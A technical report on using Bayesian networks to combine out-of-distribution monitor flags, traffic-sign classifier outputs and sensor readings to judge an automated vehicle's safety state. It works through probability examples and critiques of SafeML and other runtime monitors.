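# Combining out-of-distribution flags with sensor and classifier evidence in a Bayesian network to infer the safety state of an automated vehicle

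## Background: unfamiliar inputs, runtime monitors and Bayesian networks

An automated vehicle reads road signs with a classifier, a program trained on labelled images to sort new ones into a fixed set of classes. Classifiers make more mistakes on images unlike those they were trained on, so engineers add a monitor that warns when an image looks unfamiliar. The monitor also makes mistakes. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each, can combine the warning with the classifier's output, the accuracy of the sensors, the vehicle's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. It then gives a probability for each of several predefined safety states, each linked to an action such as carrying on, slowing down or braking hard.

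Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built such a network for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at a set distance. In one test image, their classifier, trained on a German collection of sign images, read a dark, partly covered 70 km/h sign as 60. A follower would then slow down unnecessarily. The classifier also read an 80 km/h sign as 120, which is worse because a follower driving at 110 would then count as obeying the limit. The speedometer and distance sensor would not reveal either error.

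### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

The last step of a typical image classifier, called softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one across the classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) warns against reading the largest number as the probability that the label is right, because softmax only rescales scores and often yields overconfident predictions. If every class is a kind of sign, the numbers must add up to one over those signs even when the image is very dark or shows no sign at all.

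A classifier can mislabel unfamiliar objects even when it has a class for unknown ones. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran a sign reader with such a class on video from Indian roads. It correctly labelled one unfamiliar board "unknown", but labelled a large decorative roadside board a direction sign with 89% confidence. Their system compares labels over successive frames to filter out momentary errors, and locks onto a label that recurs with an average confidence above 60%. It would therefore lock onto the wrong label if that label recurred at 89%.

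The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it learned from. The darkened sign is an example of what Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. A 70 sign still means 70 at night, but its pixels fall in a region where the classifier had few training examples, and training did not ensure that it would behave sensibly there.

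The effect can be large. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test that split the ten largest classes of the same German collection into dark and bright images. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy under the change in brightness. More night-time training data would presumably help, but *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) finds such datasets scarce. It also points out that many signs differ only in small symbols or numerals.

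Ordinary driving also produces images that benchmarks leave out. Mishra and colleagues tested three existing sign readers on a curated set of still images and on the full videos from which those stills came. The camera, roads and weather were the same, but the curators had removed frames with severe glare or motion blur. All three systems scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the full videos, using a standard detection score.

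### What a runtime monitor adds

A runtime monitor runs alongside the classifier while the vehicle drives and triggers a corrective action when it detects signs of failure. This report concerns monitors that output an out-of-distribution (OOD) flag, a yes-or-no signal that an input looks unlike the training data. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use SafeML, a family of monitors that measure the statistical distance between runtime inputs and training data.

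OOD is easy to confuse with ODD, the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day. The manufacturer documents these conditions. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, as the law firm Sidley explains in its briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

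The training data, by contrast, are whatever the developers managed to collect. Hodge and colleagues show the difference with traffic signs:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe.
- A rare European sign lies inside that ODD, but if only a few training images contain it, the classifier may never learn it.
- Even a sign with enough training images can fall into a gap in the model, if the developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the model failed to learn that one class.

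Much as in the second case, a vehicle approved for night driving that encounters a darkened sign is operating where its makers intended, but its classifier may not handle the input reliably. Researchers differ on how OOD detection relates to the ODD. Hodge and colleagues use OOD detection to identify when a vehicle leaves its ODD, whereas *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD detection and ODD monitoring as separate tasks. The separation seems more useful here because the darkened sign can raise an OOD flag while the vehicle is still within its ODD.

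Dario and colleagues also distinguish both tasks from a third, detecting the inputs on which a particular model will fail. A vehicle would ideally have this information, but an OOD flag is at best a rough proxy for it, because models often cope with unfamiliar images and sometimes fail on familiar ones.

### Why the vehicle needs more than the flag

The simplest use of the flag is as a switch. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that switches perception from the vehicle's AI components to a deterministic path that uses no AI when a scene looks unknown. This rule is easy to understand and test, but every false alarm triggers the switch, and the vehicle keeps relying on its AI components when they misread a scene that the monitor doesn't flag.

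Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a vehicle at a distance from the one ahead using its own sensors, such as radar or lidar. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds wireless data from vehicles ahead or from the roadside, according to FAME's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary. The extra data allow faster responses and shorter gaps. A paper on definitions and operating concepts, *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, reserves the term for following at a constant time gap and "platooning" for following at a constant distance, but Arshadizadeh and colleagues use CACC for the platoon itself. When normal operation is no longer justified, the vehicle enters a fallback, a more cautious mode, which in their platoon means switching from CACC to ACC. If the switch is needless, the follower unnecessarily loses some of the fuel savings and road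 capacity that were the reason for platooning.

How much a misread sign matters depends on which signs the classifier confused. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades misreadings from 0 to 2. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing scores 0, while mistaking a 30 limit for an 80 scores 2. Speed and distance also matter, since a vehicle following at a long distance has time to recover from an error that would be dangerous at close range. The distance reading can itself be wrong. The vehicle therefore has to judge its safety from several signals that are each wrong some of the time. Probabilities allow a strong signal to outweigh a weak one, which a chain of if-then rules has no obvious way to do.

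### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl devised Bayesian networks in 1985 to model how people combine data from several sources into one coherent interpretation (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019, *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)*). A network has one node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y and means that Y depends directly on X. Arrows often run from cause to effect. Following the arrows from a node never leads back to that node.

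Each node has a conditional probability table (CPT), which gives the probabilities of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only one set of probabilities, its base rates, which give how often each value occurs before taking into account evidence about the present case.

Together the tables fix the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every possible combination of values. The chain rule for Bayesian networks says how:

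P(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × P(V₂ | parents of V₂) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Any joint distribution equals a product in which each variable is conditioned on all the variables before it. A Bayesian network conditions each variable only on its parents, so it needs fewer numbers, and the difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For twelve yes-or-no variables, a full joint table needs 4,095 separate numbers, while a network in which no node has more than two parents needs at most 48.

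Evidence is what the vehicle has observed. Hard evidence fixes a variable at one value ("the flag is up"), while soft evidence only makes some values more likely than others. After taking the evidence into account, the network yields new probabilities for the remaining variables, and these are their posterior. The step from an observed effect back to its cause uses Bayes' rule:

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect)

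### A three-variable example

A network with three true-or-false variables shows most of what happens in a large one. Shift is true when an image comes from conditions unlike the training data. Flag is true when the monitor raises its flag, and Misread is true when the classifier gets the sign wrong. Arrows run from Shift to both Flag and Misread. The vehicle observes only Flag when it makes a decision.

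Suppose that 2% of images are shifted, so P(shift) = 0.02, and that the other two nodes have these tables:

| | Image shifted | Image normal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the flag | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Classifier misreads the sign | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any vehicle. By the chain rule, the probability that all three variables are true is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.0054.

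Now the flag goes up. It can do so on a shifted image or on a normal one, so its overall probability is

P(flag) = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

and Bayes' rule gives

P(shift | flag) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The monitor flags 90% of shifted images, but a flagged image is still more likely to be normal than shifted because the base rate of shifted images is low. Out of 10,000 images, 200 are shifted, and the monitor flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 normal images, which produces 490 false alarms.

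The probability of a misread follows by averaging over the two possibilities for Shift:

P(misread | flag) ≈ 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.02 ≈ 0.095

Without a flag, P(shift) falls to 0.002 / 0.933, or about 0.002, and the same averaging gives P(misread | no flag) ≈ 0.021. This is only a little below the prior probability of a misread, 0.0256, which a flag nearly quadruples.

The 10,000 images contain 256 misreads, and about 192 of these (three quarters) are not flagged. Nearly all of the unflagged misreads are ordinary errors on normal images, which are 49 times as common as shifted ones. Even a perfect detector of shift would miss most of the misreads here, because shift is only a rough proxy for error. This is a good reason not to assume that the classifier has read an unflagged image correctly.

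The base rate also varies from road to road. If the monitor and the classifier keep exactly the same tables and only P(shift) changes, the results are:

| P(shift) before evidence | P(shift) after a flag | P(misread) after a flag | P(misread) without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.027 |

The top row might describe a sunny motorway much like the training images, and the bottom row a rainy night. A flag from the same monitor indicates almost nothing in the first setting but a one-in-four chance of a misread in the second. A network with a single fixed value for P(shift) will be wrong in at least one of the two settings.

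The network links Flag and Misread only through Shift, so all of these results also depend on the assumption that, once it is known whether the image is shifted, the flag gives no further information about the classifier's error. That may not hold in practice. Arshadizadeh and colleagues compare each image with training images of the class that the classifier predicted, so a wrong prediction can itself help to raise the flag. If it does, a flag is stronger evidence of a misread than this network implies, and an accurate model would need a direct arrow from Misread to Flag.

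## How a distribution-shift monitor produces its flag

The worked example used assumed flag rates of 90% for shifted images and 5% for normal ones. A real monitor's rates depend on how it measures difference, how much data it compares at once and where its designers set the threshold for raising a flag.

The original SafeML monitor (*SafeML*, 2020) collects a batch of runtime inputs and warns if their distribution is too far from that of the training data. It doesn't need correct labels for these inputs, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have, and engineers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining.

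The comparison uses the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), a curve that gives the share of the data at or below each value. Two data sets from the same distribution have nearly the same curve. Measures of the gap between two curves include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between them.

### From pixels to a distance

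Arshadizadeh and colleagues apply SafeML to one image at a time. The classifier first predicts which sign the image shows. The monitor then splits the image into red, green and blue channels, each a set of brightness values, and compares each channel with the same channel in the training images of the predicted sign. It uses the predicted sign because the true sign is unknown.

If P is the distribution of brightness in the image and Q is the distribution in the training images, the Wasserstein distance is

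W(P, Q) = inf over γ in Γ(P, Q) of ∫ ‖x − y‖ dγ(x, y)

Here γ is a plan for turning P into Q by moving probability from brightness x to brightness y, Γ(P, Q) is the set of all such plans, and "inf" selects the lowest cost. In other words, W is the smallest average distance by which the values in one distribution have to move to produce the other. For single numbers such as brightness values, it equals the area between the two ECDFs, F and G:

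W(P, Q) = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

For two samples of equal size, W is the average absolute difference between their values after both are sorted and paired in order. Suppose a dark image has four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the training data have four pixels at 20, 60, 80 and 120. The differences are 10, 40, 50 and 80, so W = 180 / 4 = 45.

Rearranging the four pixels would not change the distance. A sharp 60 sign and a sharp 80 sign in the same light have nearly the same brightness values, so this kind of distance can show that an image is dark but can hardly distinguish one numeral from another. The histograms in Arshadizadeh and colleagues' paper pool all the pixels in a channel, which suggests that their monitor works this way. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, describes an earlier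 version that compares images pixel by pixel, which keeps the information about position but requires every sign to be in the same place in its image.

### From a distance to a flag

A distance of 45 is neither large nor small until there is something to compare it with. The monitor therefore estimates how often a distance that large would arise by chance, using a bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from existing data:

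p = (1/B) × Σ 1[ W(X*_b, X_train) ≥ W(X̂, X_train) ], summed over b = 1, …, B

X̂ is the new image, X_train is the training data, and X*_b is the b-th of B random samples. 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so p is the share of random samples at least as far from the training data as the new image. If the new image is at a distance of 45 and 4 of 1,000 samples are at least that far away, p = 0.004.

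This produces one p-value per colour channel, and the smallest decides:

Unreliable = 0 if min(p_R, p_G, p_B) > 0.01, and 1 otherwise

An image with p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20 therefore raises the flag, because one channel is below 0.01.

The sentence after this formula contradicts it, stating that the monitor flags an input "only if all three colour channels" deviate significantly. It also gives the condition for significance as p > 0.01, which is backwards. The next sentence returns to the rule that one channel is enough, which is probably the intended rule because it matches the formula and the paper calls the criterion conservative. Still, anyone reimplementing the monitor from the prose could build a very different one. For example, a monitor using the all-three rule would not flag the image above.

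The choice has a large effect on false alarms. If each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the channels are independent, the one-channel rule gives

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

or about 3% false alarms, while the all-three rule gives 0.01³, or one in a million. Real colour channels are far from independent, since a dark image is usually dark in all three. If they always agreed, both rules would give 1%. A designer who wants at most 1% overall can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here this means flagging an image if any channel falls to 0.0033 or below, and the 1% limit then holds however strongly the channels are correlated.

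These rates are per image, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second and has a sign in view for two seconds produces 60 images of it. With a 3% false-alarm rate per image, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84% if the errors were independent. Successive frames look alike, so the real chance is lower, but it will still exceed the rate for a single image unless the vehicle combines the flags over several frames.

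### Results on misread signs

Arshadizadeh and colleagues report six p-values for the misread 70 and 80 signs. All were 0.0000 to four decimal places, so the monitor flagged both images. The distances were between 0.0005 and 0.0006 for the 70 sign and 0.0004 in every channel for the 80 sign.

This is weak evidence that the monitor can tell good readings from bad ones, because both images were misreads. A monitor that flagged every image would have produced the same p-values. In a later set of scenarios, the classifier had read the sign correctly in two of the eight flagged cases. The researchers chose those scenarios, so two in eight is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate. They also acknowledge that SafeML occasionally fails to flag a misread, but give no rate.

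The distances seem too small if brightness runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, a distance of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step between the 256 levels of an ordinary digital image. The first sign was visibly dark and partly covered, so it should be much further than that from the training images. Presumably the distances are on another scale, which the paper doesn't give.

The bootstrap formula also does not specify what a random sample X*_b consists of. This matters because the monitor compares one image with a whole class. The training set for the 60 km/h sign contains 1,410 images, according to Aslansefat and colleagues, and together these images cover a wider range of light than any single one.

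An extreme case shows the problem. Suppose that half of the training images for a sign come from daytime, with every pixel at brightness 0.8, and half from dusk, with every pixel at 0.2. Any single image then lies 0.3 from the pooled training pixels, because half of its pixels have to move by 0.6. There are two obvious ways to draw the random samples:

- If each sample consists of 900 pixels drawn from the pool, it will contain roughly equal numbers of bright and dark pixels and will typically lie only about 0.01 from the pool. No sample comes near 0.3, so every image gets a p-value of zero and raises the flag, including every image in the training set.
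- If each sample is a whole training image, it also lies 0.3 from the pool, and every image gets a p-value of one.

Real classes are less extreme, but pixels within one photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so drawing individual pixels will make ordinary images look unusual. The first method would produce p-values of zero, like those of the misread signs, for nearly any image, but a sound method would also produce them for a very strange image. Running the monitor on a few hundred correctly read signs not used in training would show which explanation is right. If it flags many more than 3% of them, the test is not working as intended.

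### What the p-value leaves out

Even a correctly built p-value measures how detectable a difference is, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. For example, if a simpler test checks for a change in average brightness and the average has moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, 100 independent pixels would typically give a p-value of about 0.32, and the monitor would not raise a flag. The same change across 900 pixels, the number in a 30 × 30 image, would give a p-value of about 0.003, and the monitor would raise a flag. A higher-resolution camera could therefore lead to more flags without the classifier making more mistakes.

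The p-value is the chance of a distance at least this large if the image comes from the training distribution, not the probability of a misread. Calculating the probability of a misread would also require a base rate and error rates, as in the worked example. Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe SafeML as deriving "prior probabilities that reflect the likelihood of reasoning failure", but the three formulas do not produce such a probability.

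Aslansefat and colleagues, who introduced the bootstrap p-value into SafeML, used it only to filter distances. They ran 1,000 bootstrap iterations and discarded every distance whose p-value was not below 0.05, because it might be noise. They then compared the remaining distances with a threshold set by a safety expert. Depending on the result, the vehicle would accept the classifier's reading, collect more data or ask a human to decide. The newer design uses the p-value alone, so it treats a slight but statistically significant shift the same as a drastic one, whereas the earlier design also took the size of the shift into account.

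### How many images, and how far is too far

Earlier versions of SafeML also judged batches of images. Aslansefat and colleagues used a batch of 15 and conceded that a monitor may react too slowly to a sudden change if it has to fill a buffer first.

In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) looked for a systematic way to choose the batch size and the threshold, which earlier work had left to the user. They trained classifiers to recognise safe, moderate and dangerous driving in a simulator. They then used a power analysis, which calculates how much data a test needs to detect a difference reliably. It gave 91 samples, which they raised to 120 as a safety margin. Collecting 120 samples at 30 a second takes four seconds, in which a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h covers about 120 metres. Judging single images avoids this delay but loses the averaging that made the batch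 distances dependable.

They set the threshold by starting at the typical distance between misclassified data and the training data, then raising it step by step while counting correct and false alarms. The test was lenient because it compared batches in which every classification was wrong with batches in which 80% were right, and left out everything in between. They found a workable threshold for three of the four distance measures in moderate driving, but the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse in dangerous driving.

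The same study reports a clean separation between correct and incorrect readings of German traffic signs. But the classifier was 99.73% accurate and made too few mistakes to test the monitor, so the researchers left one type of sign out of its training, which cut its accuracy to 97.5%. Most of the errors were therefore on signs the classifier had never learned. Detecting those errors is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether SafeML would notice the classifier misreading an ordinary 70 speed-limit sign as a 60.

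*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, a follow-up by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), shows that the monitor's errors depend heavily on its threshold. The researchers corrupted sign images with effects such as fog and frost, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 64%, and judged the images in batches of 50. With a Wasserstein threshold from the earlier study, the monitor rejected 517 batches, 353 of them wrongly, and missed no bad ones. With a retuned threshold, it rejected only 71, 61 of them wrongly, and missed 100 bad ones. These counts are only a rough guide because they imply different totals of bad batches (164 and 110), but neither threshold gave a usable monitor. The team therefore replaced the yes-or-no output with a graded estimate of the expected error rate. At a comparable setting, this version rejected 129 batches, 20 of them wrongly, and missed 27 bad ones.

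They also warn that raw pixels can give poor results, because a single pixel is not a meaningful feature of an image. Both studies instead used the outputs of the classifier's last layer, and the 2023 study condensed 100 of these into 11 numbers. In that study, the Wasserstein distance was also among the quickest to reject a batch. Arshadizadeh and colleagues combine the Wasserstein distance with raw pixels, single images and a fixed threshold, so the earlier results don't carry over to their monitor. Threshold tuning remains a challenge for SafeML in general, according to *Q-SafeML* (2025), although researchers have proposed ways to automate it.

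### Unusual, outside the ODD, or wrong

A perfectly tuned version of this monitor would still only establish that an image is unusual. Whether the vehicle is outside its ODD and whether the classifier has misread the sign are separate questions, and the answers can come apart in almost any combination:

| Situation | Unusual image? | Outside the ODD? | Misread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark 70 sign read as 60 by a vehicle approved for night driving | Yes | No | Yes |
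| Foggy sign read correctly by a vehicle approved for fog | Yes | No | No |
| Clear, ordinary sign misread | No | No | Yes |
| Clear, familiar sign read correctly in a town by a vehicle approved only for motorways | No | Yes | No |

Researchers long judged monitors by the first of these columns. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that the last column is what matters for safety. They proposed judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection, and warned that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and adds that it is more practical, because a prediction is either right or wrong, while there is no exact agreement on which inputs count as OOD.

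Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that many popular methods don't even detect OOD inputs, because they rely on a classifier that never had to learn what sets such inputs apart. Some of these methods measure how far the classifier's internal features are from those seen in training, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

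In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The training task did not require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network placed dogs among the cats in its feature space. A standard feature-distance score reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On harder data sets, even a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not cleanly separate them using the classifier's features, so no better distance measure would have solved the problem.

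SafeML has this problem when it uses last-layer features, since a sign that the classifier confuses with a 60 may also have the features of a 60. Using raw pixels avoids the problem because they don't depend on what the classifier learned, but SafeML then mostly measures light and colour.

### How well OOD scores predict errors

Two experiments from 2026 measured the mismatch between unusual inputs and wrong predictions. Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a vision system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their OOD monitor, which resembles a pixel-based SafeML, measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme relative to the training data. They compared it with an ODD monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and with a monitor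 that checks for unusual values in the model's last layer before its output.

The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The first two columns below come from the experiment, as percentages of all images, and the last two follow from them by division:

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
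|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 20% |
| Last layer | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% | 18% |

An OOD flag barely changed the odds of an error. The monitor rejected 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 3.9%. The last-layer monitor did better, but it too missed four in five errors.

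Dario and colleagues found that the OOD and last-layer monitors together caught errors on 7.1% of images, nearly the sum of what each caught alone. They take near-additive gains like this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The gain is poor evidence of that on these images, because combining the last-layer monitor with random rejections at the OOD monitor's rate would also have caught errors on about 7.1%.

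In the second experiment, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*) counted an image as unsafe if an object detector missed any pedestrian in it. Three established OOD scores, all based on the detector's internal features, had AUROCs between 52.5% and 54.3% at telling unsafe images from safe ones. Missed pedestrians are often small or partly hidden, and a street scene with a partly hidden person in it is not unusual.

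### Monitors that predict errors directly

To build their own monitor, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the detector on tens of thousands of images, labelled each one according to whether the detector had missed a person, and trained the monitor to predict the label. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and warns when the two are inconsistent. It reached an AUROC of 92.9%.

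Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. In the images that the new monitor accepted, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5%. The three OOD scores raised the figure to only 65.1% to 65.5%.

Part of this advantage comes from the training labels, which the OOD scores didn't use. A simpler monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so labels alone don't explain the result. When the researchers kept both sets of features but replaced their similarity measure with an ordinary small network, the monitor still reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the labels with both sets of features. The method has to run a second large model alongside the detector, and the researchers say the resulting delay is a problem for real-time use.

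*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that needs no second model. It checks whether the features a model normally relies on are present inside the model when it makes a prediction. If they are missing, the monitor would discard the answer, even if the image looks valid and the model is confident. This paper, too, calls its method out-of-model-scope detection, although the monitor tests whether the features are present, not whether the prediction is correct. The paper also uses "OOD" for checks on a model's outputs, whereas Dario and colleagues reserve the term for checks on inputs. A claim that an "OOD monitor" works well therefore means little without knowing what the monitor examines.

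### What an input check can still catch

The performance of a monitor that learns from past failures is limited by the examples it learns from. The AUROC of the monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues fell from 92.9% to 80.3% under distribution shift, in tests with sketches, paintings, bad weather and other unfamiliar material. Two of the three OOD scores improved, to 66.2% and 68.9%. The trained monitor was still better on average, but an OOD score did better on two of the six kinds of material. With sketches, for instance, the detector found 34.1% of the people in the images that the best OOD score accepted, compared with 29.5% in those that the trained monitor accepted.

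Monitors that depend on the model's own outputs have a deeper weakness, which is that whatever confuses the model can also confuse the monitor. Dario and colleagues demonstrated this by degrading their runway images. The figures are percentages of all images in each condition:

| Degradation | Model errors | OOD monitor: errors / correct results rejected | Last-layer monitor: errors / correct results rejected |
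|---|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Severe brightness change | 60.5% | 60.5% / 39.5% | 20.4% / 9.8% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

Under severe noise, the model misclassified four out of five images. The last-layer monitor missed nearly all of these errors, while the OOD monitor caught every one. The strongest reason to keep an OOD flag is that it checks the input, so it doesn't depend on the model showing signs of error.

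The OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting every noisy image, including those the model got right. In severe fog it rejected about 95% of images, although the model handled 71% of them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider such unnecessary rejections acceptable because these degradations are rare in practice. That is plausible for an aircraft whose ODD is limited to clear daylight, but a road vehicle approved for night and rain would encounter dark and blurred signs every day.

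The flag also does not cover every kind of degradation. With medium frosted blur, the classifier was wrong less often on images that the OOD monitor flagged (31%) than on those it let through (41%), presumably because this blur hardly affects the four properties the monitor measures. Ferreira and colleagues advise testing a monitor separately against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, since its ability to detect errors may vary between threats. They expect most general-purpose monitors to miss images that an attacker has made by manipulating familiar ones.

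In these experiments, the OOD flag could detect a change in conditions, such as the camera starting to produce noisy images, on which the model fails far more often than usual. It was nearly useless for identifying which of those images the model got wrong.

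## How classifier outputs, sensor accuracy and vehicle measurements become evidence

The classifier provides information about which sign the vehicle has passed, the speedometer about its speed, and the distance sensors about how close it is to the vehicle ahead. An OOD flag provides none of this information. For each classifier output or sensor reading, the network's designer has to choose the node at which it enters and how much uncertainty to assign to it.

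### The classifier's label

The simplest choice is to enter the predicted label as hard evidence, as Arshadizadeh and colleagues do. The label sets the state of a node for the classifier's decision, and the next node converts it to a number, so "60 km/h sign" becomes a speed limit of 60 km/h. Entering the label as certain is justified because the vehicle knows which label its classifier produced. But the conversion also assumes that the label is correct, so if the classifier reads a 60 sign as 80, the network compares the vehicle's speed with the wrong limit.

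The alternative is to have one node for the actual sign and another for the label, with an arrow from sign to label. Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015), in *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks*, consider this the ideal way to model an imperfect sensor. They also describe a shortcut that gives the same result without a permanent extra node, called likelihood evidence or virtual evidence. For a variable X with values x₁ to xₘ, it consists of the probability of the observation under each value:

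L(X) = P(obs | x₁) : P(obs | x₂) : … : P(obs | xₘ)

Only the ratios matter, so the numbers need not add up to one. The network multiplies them by the probabilities it already had and rescales the result:

P(xᵢ | obs) = L(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Σⱼ L(xⱼ) × P(xⱼ)

For a classifier, these likelihoods can come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class received each label in a test. Suppose that a test contained 400 images of 60 signs and 600 images of 80 signs (again, the numbers are illustrative):

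| True sign | Read as 60 | Read as 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| 80 | 12 | 588 | 600 |

The vehicle now reads a sign as 80. The likelihood is 20/400 = 0.05 if the sign is a 60 and 588/600 = 0.98 if it is an 80, so the reading favours 80 by 19.6 to 1. If 90% of the signs on this stretch of road are 60s and 10% are 80s, then

P(80 | read as 80) = 0.98 × 0.10 / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.098 / 0.143 ≈ 0.69

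The classifier read the sign as 80 and was right on 97% of the test images, but there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the limit is 60, because 80 signs are rare on this road.

To give a likelihood, each count in a confusion matrix has to be divided by the total for its true class. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* builds confusion matrices from the German sign collection but divides every count by the total number of images. This suits its purpose of calculating how much each kind of error contributes to the overall risk, but it does not produce likelihoods. In the example, dividing this way would give 0.020 and 0.588, and using those values as likelihoods would raise the posterior for 80 from 69% to 77% only because the test contained more 80 signs than 60 signs.

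Test sets can also be too small to reveal rare errors. The best classifier in that study was 98.5% accurate on about 6,300 images, which means about 93 errors. With 43 classes, there are 1,806 ways to mistake one sign for another, so at least 1,700 cells of its confusion matrix must be zero. A likelihood of zero rules a value out whatever the other evidence. But even if none of 300 test images of a 120 sign is misread as 60, the true rate of that error could plausibly be as high as 1%. A designer should therefore replace the zeros with small positive numbers.

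A confusion matrix is also valid only for conditions like those of the test. When the researchers slightly changed the pixels to mislead the same type of classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 55%. A Bayesian network could hold separate matrices for day, night and rain, and select one using a node that represents the current conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes networks that take such conditions as input, with "weather = rainy" entered as hard evidence when the vehicle detects rain.

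### Entering a probability instead

A confusion matrix gives the same likelihoods for a sharp 80 sign and a barely legible one, as long as the classifier reads both as 80. A probability for the individual image would be more informative, but there are two ways to enter it into the Bayesian network, and they can give very different results.

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, illustrates this with a disease that affects 1% of people. The test for it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as the new probability of a positive result and averages over the two possibilities:

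0.8 × P(disease | positive) + 0.2 × P(disease | negative) ≈ 12%

Pearl's method treats 80 to 20 as a likelihood ratio and combines it with the low prior probability of a positive result, which gives a posterior probability of about 3%.

Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. Ben Mrad and colleagues use "probabilistic evidence" only for a probability that already takes everything known into account and should therefore replace the network's own. Likelihood evidence expresses only the strength of the new observation. They found that researchers and software makers use "soft evidence" for both. In 2014, four of the nine Bayesian network programs they compared used "soft evidence" to mean likelihood evidence.

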